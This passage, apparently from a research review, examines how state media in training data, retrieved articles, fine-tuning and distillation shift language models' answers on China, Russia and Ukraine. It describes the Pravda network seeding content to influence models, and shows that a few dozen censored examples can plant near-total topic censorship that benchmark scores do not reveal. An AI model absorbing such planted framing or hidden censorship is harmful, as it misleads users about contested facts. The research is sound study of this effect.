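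State media here includes public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets such as Russia's RT. The researchers classed outlets as controlled if a government controls their editorial line, and as independent otherwise. In the English collection, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, while state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all pages. Controlled outlets therefore grew from about 0.14% to 0.18% of the collection, and independent ones shrank from about 0.22% to 0.01%.

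| Share of English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets supplied only slightly more of the collection in 2025 than in 2013. Their share of state media rose steeply mainly because the independent outlets almost disappeared.

The share of pages from controlled outlets rose in 2016, when their number more than doubled while the number from independent outlets held steady. The share rose again from early 2023 to mid-2025, from about two-thirds to 93%, as the number of pages from independent outlets fell to a fraction of its earlier level and the number from controlled outlets changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute this later rise to publishers blocking web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for archives such as Common Crawl.

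The figures also depend on the year of the labels. In 2025, State Media Monitor reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled. The researchers applied the 2025 labels to every year, so even Voice of America's articles from 2013 count as controlled. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises, from 33% to 82%, so the reclassification adds 11 points to the 2025 figure but does not create the trend.

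Media labelled "controlled" come from governments that oppose each other. Under the 2025 labels, controlled American outlets supplied about 9.2 million English pages, more than Russia's 8.3 million. So a growing share of controlled media would not necessarily push a model towards any one country.

State media make up a much larger share of the text in some small languages. In FineWeb-2, they supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages, mostly from controlled outlets. The Uyghur share amounts to fewer than 30,000 pages out of about 166,000. A high share doesn't always mean government control, since state media also supplied 7.7% of pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, all from independent outlets.

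Li and colleagues found that state media supplied only 0.2% of Chinese pages, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues matched to state material in CulturaX. The two figures come from different collections. Li and colleagues counted only pages on media companies' own sites, while Waight and colleagues also counted government sites and copies elsewhere. The 0.2% figure therefore doesn't show that the state's wording is rare in Chinese pages.

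Even a very large imbalance between two states' media does not predict which side a model will take. Li and colleagues found about 216,000 English articles from state-controlled Russian outlets but only about 4,000 from Ukrainian ones. The Russian articles described Crimea as "rejoining" Russia, while the Ukrainian articles said Russia had annexed it. Yet the models in Chupilkin's test favoured Ukraine in every language, so something else must have outweighed the Russian outlets' advantage in numbers.

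### When a chatbot retrieves state media

State media can also affect a chatbot's answers through the documents it retrieves, even if those documents weren't in its training data. Li and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 which country each territory in the 251 BorderLines disputes belonged to. Before each answer, the software found the articles closest in meaning to the question and added them to the prompt.

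The researchers varied the language of the articles, using either the states' English-language articles, written mainly for foreign readers, or articles in the states' own languages. They also varied whose articles each model received. In one version, a question in Russian came with articles from Russian outlets only, and a question in Ukrainian with articles from Ukrainian outlets only. In the other, the model received articles from a pool that included every claimant's media.

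They measured how far the answers depended on the language of the question by calculating

bias = (A − B) / B,

where A is how often the model agreed with Wikipedia when they asked in the language of the country that controls the territory, and B is how often it agreed when they asked in the rival claimants' languages. If a model agreed with Wikipedia 80% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, its bias would be 100%.

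When each question came with English articles from only one claimant's outlets, the bias exceeded 100% for Llama and Command-R. In the original BorderLines test, which used no retrieved articles, the same measure was 21.6% for GPT-4. Articles in the states' own languages produced less bias than their articles in English. The English articles may be more partisan, or the models may adopt a position more readily from English text, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

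Pooling articles from all the claimants reduced the bias and made answers more consistent across languages for every model, but it also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. The four models, two kinds of article and two ways of selecting outlets gave 16 combinations. Adding state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in eight, raised it in two and made little difference in six. When the models retrieved Wikipedia articles instead, agreement rose in seven of eight combinations and stayed about the same in the other.

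Agreement with Wikipedia is an imperfect measure of accuracy because the states dispute who owns these territories. The bias results are more informative about stance. They also come closer to testing causation than a search through training data can, because the researchers change the text each model receives while keeping its parameters fixed. The effect lasts only while the articles are in the prompt.

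The experiment shows that a chatbot can change its answer after reading state media, but not how often this happens in practice. The researchers gave the models only state media, whereas a search engine would usually return a mixture of sources. All four models also date from 2024, and newer ones may handle partisan sources differently.

There is some evidence that real chatbots use such material. DFRLab, a research group that investigates influence campaigns, found that popular chatbots cited sites from the Pravda network (*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, 2025). The network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. Wikipedia articles also cited these sites, which gives the network's claims another way into training text.

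The network can also reach models through training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding the network's pages in Common Crawl and signs that models have learned from them. It concludes that the network's operators almost certainly intend to influence language models.

### What a search of the text cannot find

Companies keep their commercial training sets secret, which limits all of these searches. Waight and colleagues call for more transparency in Good Authority. Until companies provide it, CulturaX and FineWeb can only show what a developer would have found on the open web. Open collections also differ from one another. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* gives a match rate of 2.1% for mC4, one of CulturaX's five sources, compared with 1.64% overall.

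Developers also filter what they collect, which could reduce or increase the share of state text. They might exclude state outlets or remove repeated passages, but a filter that selects well-edited prose could keep official articles while discarding forum posts that criticise them.

Technical decisions can have a similar effect. FineWeb's builders removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because models performed worse when trained on data with both kinds removed. As a result, only 21 million of the 79 million articles in the English part of WorldStateMedia are distinct. A model trained on all of them would process each distinct article almost four times on average, and repetition makes memorisation more likely.

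Censorship is harder to trace because it removes text. Suppose people publish 1,000 pages about a protest, of which 300 give the official account and 700 criticise the government. If censors delete 600 of the critical pages before a crawler saves them, the official account's share rises from 30% to 75%. Researchers who searched for official text would find the same 300 pages with or without the deletions. They could see that most of the saved pages were official, but not whether the government had deleted criticism or published more than its critics.

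The same uncertainty applies to the match rate of almost 24% for pages about the Central Committee's meetings. Official text may be so common on these pages because the state publishes a lot about the meetings, censors remove other accounts, or people avoid the subject. Any of these would give a model a similar mixture of training text.

Missing text can affect a model's answers even when no propaganda replaces it. This may explain why GPT-3.5 often denied airstrikes in Steinert and Kazenwadel's study when the Turkish press had barely covered them. A search for state media would not have revealed that gap.

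Publishers that block crawlers also keep text out of the archive, usually to protect their income. This makes state-controlled outlets more prominent without any action by a government. Researchers can measure this loss by counting a publisher's pages before and after it blocks the crawlers. Measuring censorship would require a separate record of what people had written, such as copies saved before censors deleted the originals, and even that would miss what people decided not to write.

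## Experiments that change what a model is trained on

To find out whether state media changes a model's answers, researchers can train copies of one model on different text and ask them all the same questions. If the amount and method of training and the post-training are the same for every copy, differences in their answers can come only from the text or from chance variation between training runs.

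Training copies of the same model on different text is the strongest causal test available to outside researchers, because they choose the text each copy gets. American and Chinese models differ in developer, market and legal system as well as in training text. When researchers train a copy of an American model on Chinese newspaper articles, they change only its training text.

A copy of a model that is trained further on Chinese state news will differ from the original partly because it has had more training in Chinese. A good experiment therefore also trains another copy on an equal amount of other Chinese text for comparison.

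### Continued pretraining on Chinese state news

Waight and colleagues ran such an experiment on Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Meta had trained it on very little Chinese text, so its training data probably included almost no Chinese state media. The researchers used continued pretraining, which further trains an existing model to predict text from a chosen collection.

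They trained one copy of the model on scripted news, which Chinese newspapers had printed on the central government's orders, a second on other articles from the same state-controlled press, and a third on general Chinese web pages from CulturaX. All the news came from a sample of about a million articles that 46 newspapers published between 2012 and 2022. The researchers paired scripted articles with unscripted ones of similar length, from the same year and on the same broad topic, such as business or local politics. They dropped the 13% of scripted articles they couldn't match, which left 41,517 articles in each news collection. They also removed web pages that overlapped with state-coordinated text and matched the rest to the scripted articles by length.

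The researchers trained each copy on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens and saved a version after every 6,400. To use less computing power, they trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They then gave the original model and every saved version the same post-training on 6,706 instructions with example answers, nearly all in English, so that the models would answer questions.

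The test consisted of 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. For each question, GPT-4o compared the retrained model's answer with the original model's and picked the one more favourable to China. If the extra training had changed nothing, GPT-4o would have picked the retrained model's answer about half the time. After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, it picked that model's answer almost 80% of the time. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. The other two collections also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

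Two questions show how the answers differed after all 64,000 examples.

| Extra training | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
| General web pages | Yes, led by the Communist Party | Yes, under a multi-party system |
| Other state-controlled news | No, a hybrid | Yes, but candidates need government approval |
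| Scripted news | No, a people's democracy | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |

The answers about autocracy vary consistently with the amount of state control over the training text, but those about elections do not. The copy trained on web pages described the elections more favourably than the copy trained on ordinary state news, and wrongly described China's electoral system as multi-party. Single answers from such a small model are unreliable, so the result depends on the full set of questions.

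Winning 80% of comparisons measures how often the answers became more favourable, but not by how much, since a model could win most of them with slightly warmer wording. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4o judge whether each answer, on its own, reflected positively on its subject. The share of positive answers again rose most after training on scripted news.

The extra training changed the model's answers about five other countries, including the United States and Russia, much less, so it didn't simply make the model more favorable to every government.

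### What the comparison groups separate

The gap between the scripted and unscripted news is the most informative result, because both collections consist of Chinese newspaper articles on similar subjects. Something about the scripted articles themselves had an additional effect. It may have been their wording, which the state keeps consistent, or the specific subjects they covered within each broad topic. For example, an article praising a party leader and one about road repairs can both count as local politics.

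This gap also leaves out part of the government's influence, because the state controls the unscripted news too, and anything the two collections have in common cancels out. A comparison with the web pages captures more of that influence, but it also includes ordinary differences between newspapers and other websites.

Even the general web pages moved the model towards China's government. They may have contained official phrases that the researchers' filter missed, censors may have removed criticism from the Chinese internet before anyone collected the pages, or the writers may have thought well of their country. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It shows that scripted news has an effect beyond that of other Chinese text, but not how much of the other text's effect comes from the state.

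### The spread to other languages

Training on scripted news in Simplified Chinese also changed the model's answers in other languages. The effect was largest in Traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. It was smaller in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. Waight and colleagues point out that Traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean share progressively fewer tokens with Simplified Chinese. Japanese, for example, uses many Chinese characters, so training on a character in a Chinese article can affect how the model handles it in a Japanese question.

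English answers about China also became more favourable, though less so than Chinese ones. The gap between a model's Chinese and English answers may therefore understate the effect of state text, because it leaves out the shift that both languages share.

### From a small model to a commercial one

The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and smaller Meta model, and again found that training on scripted news produced more favourable answers about China, with some spread to other languages. Reducing the number of added parameters they trained made little difference to the main result.

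All three collections did move the model less when the researchers translated the post-training instructions into Chinese. The instructions' content was the same, so their language alone changed how much of the earlier training showed in the answers. A developer that does a lot of post-training in Chinese might therefore reduce the influence of state media without intending to, or increase it if its example answers repeat official positions.

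The experiment differs from commercial training in ways that probably exaggerate the effect. Llama was trained on the scripted news last, just before its brief post-training, and models tend to retain recent text better than older text. In a commercial model's training data, such articles would be scattered among everything else. The scripted news was also unusually concentrated. It made up all of the continued pretraining data for one copy of Llama, whereas state-coordinated text matched 1.64% of the Chinese pages in CulturaX.

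Llama 2 had also learned from little other Chinese text that could counteract the scripted articles. Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence in languages that are scarce in a model's training text, so the answers of a model trained on plenty of Chinese might have changed less. But the scripted articles are only part of what the Chinese state publishes, and a commercial model may be trained on far more than 64,000 examples of state text.

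The figure of 6,400 examples is therefore not an estimate of how much propaganda it takes to sway a commercial chatbot. Researchers could get closer to such an estimate by training small models from scratch on datasets that differ only in their share of state text, with the articles spread evenly through the training. Waight and colleagues present their experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism, and say they don't know how closely it resembles how companies train their models.

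### Four versions of Gemma

Retrained models are already available for many languages, and comparing them takes much less computing power than training new ones. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B and three models derived from it. Lapa was adapted for Ukrainian, Saiga was adapted for Russian, and MamayLM was built for Ukrainian users by the Bulgarian institute INSAIT.

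The researchers chose ten disputes over Russian narratives about Ukraine, including whether Ukrainians are a separate nation and whether the 2014 Euromaidan protests were an American-organised coup. For each dispute, a model had to divide 100% between the Russian narrative and the opposing position. They asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian, using two kinds of prompt. In the "expert" prompt, they told the model to act as a neutral historian, list and rank the arguments, and then give its percentages. In the conversational prompt, they asked only for a short summary of each position before the percentages.

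The table gives the average support for the position opposed to the Russian narrative, on expert prompts in Russian.

| Model | Average support | Difference from Gemma | Difference from the four-model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 70% | 0 | +1 |
| Lapa | 50.5% | −19.5 | −18.5 |
| Saiga | 78% | +8 | +9 |
| MamayLM | 77.5% | +7.5 | +8.5 |

Lapa, a model for Ukrainians, was the least resistant to Russian narratives, and Saiga, a model for Russians, was the most resistant. Kamińska and Klynina conclude that adapting a model to a community does not guarantee that it will share the community's political outlook. The results support that conclusion, especially since MamayLM, also built for Ukrainian users, scored 27 points higher than Lapa and almost the same as Saiga.

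The reason for the differences is much less clear. All four models descend from Gemma, so the differences must come from what later developers did. But those developers chose their own text, training methods and example answers, and nobody measured how these differed. Kamińska and Klynina compared existing models and can only presume what the training sets contained. To run an experiment like the one on Llama, researchers would have to train copies of Gemma themselves, with the same method, on equal amounts of Ukrainian and Russian text.

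The researchers suggest that Lapa learned mostly from literary and everyday Ukrainian, while Saiga may have learned from Russian-language writing that rebuts the Kremlin's claims. They also suggest that Lapa's extra training included little Russian, so it relied on what Gemma had already learned when asked in Russian. That last explanation doesn't fit the scores well, because Lapa should then have scored close to Gemma's 70%, but it scored 50.5%.

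Some of the gap may come from differences in how the models weigh arguments rather than in their factual knowledge. On the claim that Ukraine has a "Nazi regime", Lapa gave the opposing position 30% and Saiga gave it 95%. Both listed much the same facts, such as the poor election results of Ukraine's far-right parties. Saiga labelled the Russian arguments propaganda, while Lapa treated them as legitimate points in a historical debate. Giving both sides equal weight could explain a score near 50%, but not Lapa's 30%.

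### Why the Gemma results are less precise than they look

Kamińska and Klynina asked every question five times and got the same percentages each time, as expected, because they had set the software to pick the most probable token at every step. The repeats confirm that the settings worked, but they add no information about the models' stances. The study has 240 separate results, one for each combination of four models, ten disputes, three languages and two prompts. Each average in the table is based on only ten of them.

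With so few questions, one odd answer can noticeably shift a model's average. When the expert prompt asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a separate nation, Gemma's answer called the evidence for this much stronger but gave the position only 35%. With the conversational prompt, Gemma gave the same position 75%. If it had also given 75% with the expert prompt, its average would have been 74%, halving its 8-point gap with Saiga.

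The researchers mostly report how far each model was from the average of all four, which can mislead. If one model scores far below the others, it lowers the average and so raises the other three models' deviations. If Lapa had scored 70%, as Gemma did, Saiga's deviation would have been about +4 instead of +9, even though Saiga's answers were the same.

Measuring deviations from the four-model average also affects the comparison between languages. Added up over the ten expert questions, Lapa's deviations went from −95 in English to −185 in Russian, while Saiga's went from +55 to +90. Kamińska and Klynina interpret Saiga's rise as stronger resistance when asked in Russian. But Lapa alone could account for 30 of those 35 points. If only Lapa's answers had changed between the languages, its scores would have to fall by 120 points in total for its deviation to fall by 90. That would lower the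 four-model average by 30 points over the ten questions and raise every other model's total deviation by 30. Subtracting Gemma's score instead of the average avoids this problem, because Gemma is the common starting point.

The ranking also depends on the prompt, so a user who asks more casually might find a different model the most resistant to Russian narratives. In Russian, MamayLM's total deviation fell from +85 on the expert prompts to −3.75 on the conversational ones, while Gemma's rose from +10 to +61.25.

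### What a model learns from another model's answers

In distillation, a student model is trained on the outputs of a teacher model. If a Chinese teacher model refuses to discuss Taiwan, a student built in another country might learn to do the same. Two studies seem to disagree about how likely this is because they tested different things.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored but that three American models did not treat as unsafe. They counted an answer as censored if R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a refusal or a stock statement favouring China. Stock statements made up 97.3% of the censored answers.

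They then tried the prompts on six smaller models that DeepSeek itself had distilled from R1, using about 800,000 examples. Four were built on Alibaba's Qwen and two on Meta's Llama. The six models each censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the prompts, or about 15 to 30, and most of these concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre. A very small part of R1's censorship may therefore have passed to these models. The researchers think a few censored answers may have been among DeepSeek's training examples, but left that question for later work.

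Naseh and colleagues tested how much censored training data it takes for a model to pick up the censorship. They fine-tuned copies of a small Qwen model on the same 1,000 general examples plus between 0 and 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan, then tested them on 200 other prompts about Taiwan. With ten censored answers in the training set, the model censored 82% of the test prompts, and with 30, it censored 95.5%.

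The more censored answers about Taiwan the researchers added, the more often the student also censored other subjects that are sensitive in China. It increasingly skipped its reasoning on science questions. Its scores on mathematics and science tests changed little, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the censorship.

Because the copies differed only in the number of censored answers, this is a controlled experiment, like the one on Llama. It shows that about 3% of a small training set can make a student censor a topic almost completely. But the student came from a Chinese company and may already have tended to avoid such topics, so an American model might need more examples.

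### A student that did not inherit censorship

CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, reported a different result in July 2026. It used the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher and GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the student. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes how the two models responded to a question about detention camps for Uyghurs. The teacher answered that there was no evidence of the camps, while the student answered that evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

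CTGT tested the models with 152 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt concerned China and the other a similar subject elsewhere. For example, one pair matched the famine of China's Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. This pairing separates a reluctance to discuss China from a general reluctance to discuss terrible events. Models from four American companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated closely (0.948) with 96 scores given by people.

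On the main political pairs, the teacher's scores for the Chinese and non-Chinese prompts differed by 45.45 points. CTGT's founder, posting on Hacker News as cgorlla, wrote in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* that every student's gap was within one point of its original model's. This difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the original model's gap from the student's, shows that distillation left the student's behaviour on these prompts almost unchanged.

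The training examples covered only finance and no subjects that are sensitive in China. Several readers on the forum objected that this made the result obvious. cgorlla replied that companies usually distil models for narrow tasks like this one, and that the debate needed data. Earlier experiments that commenters cited also gave some reason to suspect a hidden effect, because a student model trained only on number sequences had picked up its teacher's preference for owls. But those two models came from the same family and probably had the same starting parameters. The theory predicted no transfer between DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, which had different starting parameters.

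CTGT's result and the experiment in *R1dacted* are therefore compatible. A student can learn censorship from very few examples if they include censored answers, and this student learned none from answers about finance. The topics a company asks the teacher about probably matter more than where the teacher was developed. The two Llama-based students that DeepSeek distilled from R1 fit this explanation. They learned from many more answers from a Chinese teacher but censored their responses to only 0.25% and 0.15% of the prompts, perhaps because few of the teacher's answers concerned politics.

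The study covers only one pair of models and, as Albergotti notes, does not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. CTGT says it will next pair a Chinese teacher model with a Chinese student model, where transfer is more likely. The company sells distilled models, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, although it says the ones it ships to customers do not use Chinese models. It has published its prompts, scoring rules and code, so others can check the result.

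CTGT's experiment did not undo any censorship, although the headline of Albergotti's article says that censorship in Chinese models "can be undone". The experiment used GPT-OSS, an American model that did not share DeepSeek's censorship before or afterwards. Companies that build on a Chinese model's own parameters start with a model that may already be censored.

### Chinese models retrained elsewhere

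Many developers add new training to models whose parameters may already contain a stance. In the first half of 2025, 39% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, were built on Qwen models, according to *Guided Intelligence* by Colville, Yang and colleagues.

Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, studied how Qwen models changed when Japanese companies retrained them for their own market. They asked 25 open-weight models 300 questions in Chinese, on subjects such as overthrowing the socialist system and splitting the nation. The questions came from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published for checking whether models meet Chinese requirements. The researchers searched the answers for phrases signalling a refusal, such as "I cannot answer", or a reservation, such as "As an AI language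 model".

| Group | Models | Refusals or reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 17 | 40.7% |
| Japanese, built on Qwen | 4 | 11.7% |
| Western (all Llama) | 4 | 5.8% |

The Japanese models avoided far fewer questions than the Chinese ones, but about twice as many as the Western ones. Ito and Takaguchi conclude that some of the retrained models kept traces of Chinese political correctness. All four Japanese models started from Qwen, but the Chinese group also included eight models from DeepSeek and two other developers, so the drop from 40.7% to 11.7% doesn't measure the effect of retraining. To measure that, the researchers would need to compare each Japanese model with the exact Qwen version it came from.

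Counting refusals also misses answers that repeat an official position. Among R1's censored answers, such stock statements outnumbered refusals by about 36 to 1. A retrained model could therefore answer every question and still describe Taiwan in Beijing's terms.

Retraining can remove refusals almost entirely. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 with 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics and released the result as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues tested R1-1776 on 10,030 prompts and found no censorship in its answers. They also got R1 itself to answer nearly all the prompts, and asked two OpenAI models which answers were more accurate. One preferred R1-1776's answers in 42% of cases and the other in 37.5%. R1 had evidently learned many of the facts it normally withheld, which suggests that much of its censorship was a learned tendency not to use them.

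Colville and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion. They work with the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, and the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency paid for their report. They tested models from ten companies, including Chinese originals and models that others had built on them. No company's models were completely free of what the Chinese Communist Party calls guidance of public opinion, meaning the selection of what people are told. Developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove this guidance. It remained in versions of DeepSeek that other developers had modified to remove refusals, and some Qwen models gave guided answers only in English.

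The report is qualitative, so it gives examples rather than rates. Its finding that "none were completely free" also applies a demanding standard, since one slanted answer is enough for a model to fail. All the models it tested had links to China, so the result doesn't show how often models without such links would fail. Still, the report examines what the models say when they do answer, which studies that count only refusals miss.

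State-friendly framing in a retrained model may come from the developer who retrained it rather than the original Chinese developer. Colville and colleagues mention cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates in which local developers adapted Chinese models to censor material on human rights or to promote narrower definitions of those rights. Such a model may also inherit part of its stance from the original. A researcher can separate the inherited part from the new part by asking both models the same questions, if the second developer discloses which model it started from. According to the report, the licences of Chinese open-weight models often don't require this disclosure.

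## Comparing models before and after post-training

A base model and the chat model built from it share the same pretraining text. If only the chat model favours a country, post-training must have either created the preference or made it visible. The comparison also tests whether pretraining text alone gives a model its stance. If Chinese web pages were enough to make a Chinese model favour China, its base model should already favour China.

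### Seven pairs of models

Bladon and Bent tested seven pairs of models from four Chinese developers, two American and one French. Each model judged the scenarios for all 28 pairings of eight countries, in English, French and Chinese. The main results use only the 31 of the 79 scenarios in which preferences reliably reversed when the question was reversed.

The table gives China's log-odds scores in English, averaged over its seven opponents. The approximate figures for Llama and Gemma follow from the study's overall average.

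| Model | Developer's country | Base model | Chat model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | China | −0.15 | 2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | China | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | China | −0.25 | 0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | China | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Llama 3 | United States | about −0.2 | −0.96 | about −0.75 |
| Gemma 4 | United States | about −0.25 | −1.01 | about −0.75 |
| Mistral | France | −0.73 | −2.77 | −2.04 |

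Qwen gave the clearest result. Bladon and Bent describe its pretraining text as mainly Chinese, yet they could not distinguish its base model from neutral (p = 0.15). The chat model's score corresponds to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Post-training multiplied the odds by about 21 (e^3.06). The paper's abstract reports an 18-fold change, but 18 is the chat model's final odds.

Qwen was also the only chat model that clearly favoured China. Baichuan's final score was too close to zero to count as a preference, and GLM and Yi ended slightly below zero. The result that best supports the study's title, *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, therefore comes from one company's model.

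### Whether the change follows the developer's country

Bladon and Bent count six of the seven families as moving towards their developer's country or region, meaning that a Chinese model moved towards China or a Western one moved away from it. If each family were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 12.5% of the time (p = 0.125). A t-test, which also accounts for the size of each change, gives p = 0.032.

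The t-test result depends on two model families with questionable measurements. Mistral's base model assigned almost no probability to the answers offered, and GLM's base model behaved unlike the others. Without those two families, the same test on the published changes gives a p-value of about 0.17.

GLM's base model had much stronger preferences between countries than the other six, with a spread of 19.9 percentage points across the eight countries, compared with 2.4 to 8.9 for the others. Post-training increased the spread in every other family but reduced GLM's to 3.8. Bladon and Bent suspect that the released "base" model had already learned from instruction-style text. They excluded the model from their claim that base models are nearly neutral, but still counted its change among the six that matched the developer's country. If the model had already had some post-training, its change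 of +1.36 doesn't measure the full effect.

Yi is the exception, since post-training moved its average score away from China. Its chat model favoured China over the United States by 1.43 and over Japan by 0.28, but it favoured every other country in the test over China, including Canada by 1.80 and France by 1.55. If the test had compared China only with the United States, the model would have looked pro-China.

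Counting Mistral as a match is debatable, because a shift away from China isn't necessarily a shift towards France. In English, Mistral's chat model disfavoured France too, with a score of −1.46. If Mistral counts as a failure, five of seven families match and the p-value of the sign test rises to 0.45. The American models' results are also hard to explain as bias towards their home country, because Llama and Gemma disfavoured China least when its opponent was the United States.

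A narrower comparison, which leaves aside the question of loyalty, is whether Chinese developers' models moved more favourably to China than Western ones did. All four Chinese families did, since even the lowest change among them, Yi's −0.25, was higher than any Western change. Seven families can be divided into groups of four and three in 35 ways, and only two of those separate the groups completely, so the probability of complete separation by chance is 2/35, or about 0.06. This suggests that Chinese and Western post-training differ, but seven families are too few to establish it.

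When Bladon and Bent switched the prompts from English to French, Mistral's score for France rose by 1.91, from −1.46 to 0.45. Their table shows that five of the other six chat models also favoured France in French, although they describe Mistral's score as the only positive one. Gemma's score was higher, at 0.57. Mistral stands out for the size of its increase, but that size is uncertain because its answer coverage also rose, from 9% in English to 60% in French.

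### What Qwen's preference responds to

Qwen's chat model strongly favoured China over Japan (4.39), the United States (4.34) and France (4.24), but its preference for China was much weaker against Venezuela (1.11) and Indonesia (0.78). Bladon and Bent interpret this as a lean against the West as much as towards China.

The preference depended much less on whether the subject was politically charged. Qwen averaged 3.10 on scenarios about sovereignty, internal affairs, technology controls and nuclear programmes, and 3.09 on more procedural subjects such as trade and airspace. Scores varied within each group, and ranged from 0.54 on technology controls to 4.95 on sovereignty. A preference this broad looks more like a general association with China than the result of example answers about a few sensitive disputes.

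The researchers also replaced the real countries with eight invented ones. Four had names that sounded Chinese, English, Arabic or Slavic, and the other four had names meant to suggest no particular background. Qwen's preference score was highest for the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong (0.88) and lowest for the English-sounding Bretherland (−1.03). Mistral's score was highest for Bretherland and well below neutral for Zhaodong.

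Zhaodong is an invented country with no record to judge, so knowledge of China's past conduct can't fully explain Qwen's preference. The name alone had some effect, although Zhaodong's score was less than a third of China's. Bladon and Bent report this test only for chat models. If Qwen's base model showed the same ranking, the association would have come from pretraining.

When the system prompt told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries, its preference for China weakened but did not disappear. Its score on the question of who acted more justifiably fell from 3.09 to 1.37, which still corresponds to odds of about 4 to 1 for China.

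When the models wrote an explanation before answering, Qwen's score fell to 0.84 and GLM's fell from −0.10 to −2.47. To find out why GLM's fell, Bladon and Bent replaced its explanation with fixed neutral text, and the score was −0.32. The content of GLM's explanation therefore caused most of its shift against China.

The drop matters for the count of six out of seven. GLM's move towards China depends on its chat model being nearly neutral, but when the chat model reasoned first, it scored further from China than the base model had without reasoning. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the researchers ran the reasoning test only on chat models. The test confirms the direction of most chat models' preferences but can't confirm that post-training changed them.

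### Creating a preference or revealing one

A low score for a base model could mean that it has no preference or that the test fails to bring one out. A simple way to describe the difference is

measured score = k × underlying preference,

where k is how strongly the model expresses its preference in this kind of test. Post-training could change the preference, k, or both.

A larger k would be enough to explain the Western models' results. Llama, Gemma and Mistral already leaned slightly against China as base models, and their chat models leaned the same way about four or five times as strongly. Post-training may only have made these models answer more decisively. All seven base models scored below zero in English. This would be expected if English text tends to be critical of China, but it could also be a quirk of the scenarios.

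A larger k can't explain Qwen's result as easily, because its score changed from slightly negative to strongly positive. Allowing for the margin of error, its base score ranges from −0.34 to 0.04. Even at the upper end, post-training would have had to strengthen an existing preference about 70-fold. Bladon and Bent therefore think post-training more likely created Qwen's preference than strengthened an existing one.

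That argument assumes that Qwen's base model based its answers on the countries' conduct rather than just picking a letter. Researchers could check this by adding scenarios in which one country is plainly at fault. If the base model chose the innocent country no more often than chance, its neutral score would be weak evidence about its view of China.

Researchers can also put worked examples in the prompt to show base models how to answer. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that Llama and OLMo base models did not give "yes" or "no" answers to political questions asked directly, but that their answers could be scored once the prompt included worked examples. Measured this way, post-training had only a small or moderate effect on most questions, though it reversed some answers, such as those of two Llama models on stay-at-home parenting. Adding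 worked examples to the geopolitical scenarios would help show whether Qwen's base model is really neutral.

Studies using other kinds of questions suggest models acquire their more stable preferences in pretraining. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3, an open American model, to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly. They called a preference deep if the model kept giving the same answer when they placed the question in 30 everyday situations, and shallow if it didn't.

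| Version of OLMo 3 | Deep preferences | Shallow preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After training on example answers | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Post-training added many preferences, but most of them depended on the wording of the question. After training on example answers, preferences that held up better when the wording and subject changed were more likely to match the base model's favourite answer. Qwen's preference for China doesn't fit this pattern well, because it survived such changes but was absent from the base model's scores. Choosing a butterfly is also very different from blaming a country, so the comparison is only an analogy.

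*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared matched base and chat models and found that the internal patterns distinguishing moral concepts were already present after pretraining. Post-training strengthened or weakened some of them. Similarly, a base model may have learned to associate China with both praise and criticism, and post-training could change which association influences its answers.

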